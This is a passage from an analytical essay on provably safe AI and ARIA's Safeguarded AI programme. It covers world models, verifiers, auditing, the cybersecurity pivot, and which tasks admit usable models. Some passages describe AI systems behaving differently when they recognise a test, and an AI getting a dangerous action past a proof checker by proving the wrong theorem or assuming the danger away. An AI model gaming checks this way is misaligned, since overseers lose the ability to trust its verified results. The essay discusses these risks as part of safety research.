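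An attacker can also choose to act on the most predictable part of the world and correct course along the way. The delivery robot stays on the pavement without predicting each slope and wheel slip, and a harmful plan could succeed the same way. Even if an accurate enough model exists, it may exist only inside the AI, where nobody can audit it.

The defender has some advantages too. The verifier doesn't have to predict the results of every plan, because it can refuse any plan it can't assess. The defender can also rebuild the target, as engineers did with seL4. But refusing plans makes a system less useful if its work requires many unfamiliar ones, and rebuilding works only for things people can rebuild.

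### Assumptions that every method makes

Dalrymple and colleagues' most general reply is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. Testing, for example, assumes that the tests resemble real use, but an AI that recognises a test may behave differently in it. A world model at least makes such beliefs explicit.

This is a good reason not to reject verification in favour of a method with the same weakness, but it doesn't show that verification is good enough. If no method can bring a task's risk below the limit, the AI shouldn't do that task.

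They go further and suggest that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it. That may be true of guarantees, but people often rely on weaker assurances. A drug trial can bound the rate of a side effect without any model of how the drug causes it, as long as later patients resemble those in the trial. For some tasks, a long supervised trial may give better evidence than a model that nobody fully believes.

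### Auditing a model of nearly everything

Kolly and Segerie describe a world model that people would check line by line, with contents drawn from a review of two million scientific papers. They expect it to be among the most ambitious scientific projects in history, although Dalrymple thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

Size alone wouldn't make the model impossible to audit. If a reviewer can check 500 lines a day, ten million lines would take about 90 person-years, and a large engineering project could supply that much labor. Checking how the lines interact would be harder, and the reviewers would also have to understand the mathematics. The plan relied on infra-Bayesianism, a framework that combines probabilities with worst cases. Kolly and Segerie report that Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop the framework, claimed that only three people in the world fully understood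 it.

They do offer a sensible way to make the model smaller, which is to leave out the most advanced physics. A verifier that rejects whatever the model doesn't cover would then also reject risky physics experiments. This would block little useful work, since hardly any useful task needs a particle accelerator. The same rule would block far more in software, where much of what people want is new.

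Kolly and Segerie would model the world from quantum chemistry upwards. Simulating the atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores, so nearly all of the model would need coarser descriptions shown to be sound.

Being accurate enough for a task is a lower standard than having a certified bound on error. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it had no certified error bound.

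Prototypes would settle more of this than further argument. Kolly and Segerie had hoped for an early one in a simple video game, but about two years later a reviewer commenting under their article found the lack of prototypes concerning. Another reviewer doubted that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory this way, and considered that the minimum for useful AI. A factory may be easier to make safe than it sounds, because fences can keep people away from the machines. Whether the robots it makes are safe after they leave is a separate and much more open question.

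### ARIA starts with cybersecurity

ARIA's programme has since changed direction, though apparently not in response to these objections. It cancelled its plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team and decided to broaden its tools for mathematical modelling and proof instead. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities the team was meant to develop seemed likely to arrive anyway.

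In a thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the amount moved was £18 million. Ammann also gives a second reason for the new direction, which is that an international consensus on using powerful AI only inside verified systems has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

Neither document gives the difficulty of modelling open environments as a reason for the change. ARIA says its conviction in the original vision is unchanged, and its *Funded projects* still lists theorists working on ways to "soundly over approximate a wide range of application domains". So the change is neither a concession to the critics nor evidence against them.

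The first applications are in cybersecurity, where AI is making attacks easier and HACMS has shown that verified software can resist them. Dalrymple also points out that information technology gives faster feedback, which matters if AI is going to change society soon. The leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The sites in these systems once communicated over dedicated wires but now often use the internet.

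The 2026 funding call described in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds verified defences, and £2 million to £3 million to a team that attacks them. Paying for attackers is a good idea because they can exploit a false assumption that no proof checker would detect.

Cybersecurity is also where the critics' argument is weakest, since engineers can redesign software until it is easy to model. Success there would be little evidence that the approach works for drug design or chatbots. The plan in the thesis is to move on to areas such as energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. For climate, epidemics and the economy, Ammann aims for better scientific models rather than certified autonomy, and suggests that verification may have to check consistency instead of correctness. A proof of consistency wouldn't limit harm,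 because a consistent model can still be wrong about what will happen.

### When proofs become cheap

AI can now produce formal proofs far faster than human experts, and people don't have to trust the AI because a checker of a few hundred lines can verify its proofs. This weakens the critics' case in two ways. First, verified systems like seL4 have been rare because the effort of proving software correct grew steeply with its size. If AI greatly reduces that effort, engineers can rebuild much more of the world's software with proofs of correctness, and the zero-day argument will apply to fewer machines. Second, a verifier can use a more detailed model, so it rejects fewer actions merely because its approximations are crude.

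Making proofs easier to produce doesn't show that a model is true. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally verified the design of a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. But software faults account for only about 20% of the risk to a Mars mission. About half of those missions have failed, so perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

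In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann warns that it is still hard to get the specification and assumptions right for a real system. The 2026 thesis predicts that trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become more common, and it includes funding for tools to help people audit them.

How well that works depends on how many assumptions there are. If AI agents write 10,000 proofs a day and each adds one new assumption, a team that can review 100 assumptions a day will see 1% of them. If all the proofs rest on the same 200 assumptions, the team can review every one in two days. But a single mistake among those 200 may then undermine thousands of proofs.

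Making proofs easier to produce also makes it easier to cheat. Dalrymple expects a proof checker to be much harder to fool than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But an AI can prove the wrong theorem, for example that the screen is correct as long as nobody connects the computer to a network. If the AI is also allowed to propose assumptions, it can get a dangerous action passed by assuming the danger doesn't exist, like the language model that deletes the running child from its program. People should therefore settle the assumptions before the search begins.

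A proof about a DNA synthesiser is also of little use to a buyer unless the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden circuits or altered parts. Cryptographic signatures and hardware that detects tampering would help, but Ammann's thesis lists the problem as an open challenge.

### Which tasks have a usable model

The critics' argument is too strong as a claim about all open environments, because people can sometimes rebuild the environment or narrow the task until a simple model is enough. The argument is much harder to answer when a system is useful only if it can act freely through people or unverified computers. Each verdict below applies only to the property named in its row.

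| Task and property | Sound and usable model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-control software without run-time errors | Exists | Engineers designed the program and know the range of each sensor |
| Keeping programs apart on a verified operating-system core | Exists | The proof covers any program, though not physical attacks such as Rowhammer |
| Delivery robot that never hits a person while moving | Exists for quiet pavements, doubtful in dense crowds | People's speeds have measurable limits, but in a crowd those limits leave no room to move |
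| Firewall between infrastructure sites that blocks forbidden traffic | Plausible | The rules are digital, and AI is making the proofs cheaper |
| Keeping a power grid stable | Plausible | The physics is well known and users average out, unless something moves them all together |
| DNA synthesiser that makes only approved sequences | Plausible | Engineers model the machine and leave the biology to a board |
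| Robot factory that doesn't injure anyone on site | Plausible | Fences and restricted access keep the environment simple |
| Deciding whether a new DNA sequence is harmless | Doubtful | Harm has many routes, and nobody can show that the list is complete |
| New software with free access to the internet that harms no other system | Doubtful | It can trigger unknown flaws in computers that nobody has modelled |
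| Chatbot that never gives harmful advice | Doubtful | Harm depends on what each reader does next |
| Trading or economic policy that never sets off a crisis | Doubtful | People change their behaviour in response to the system |
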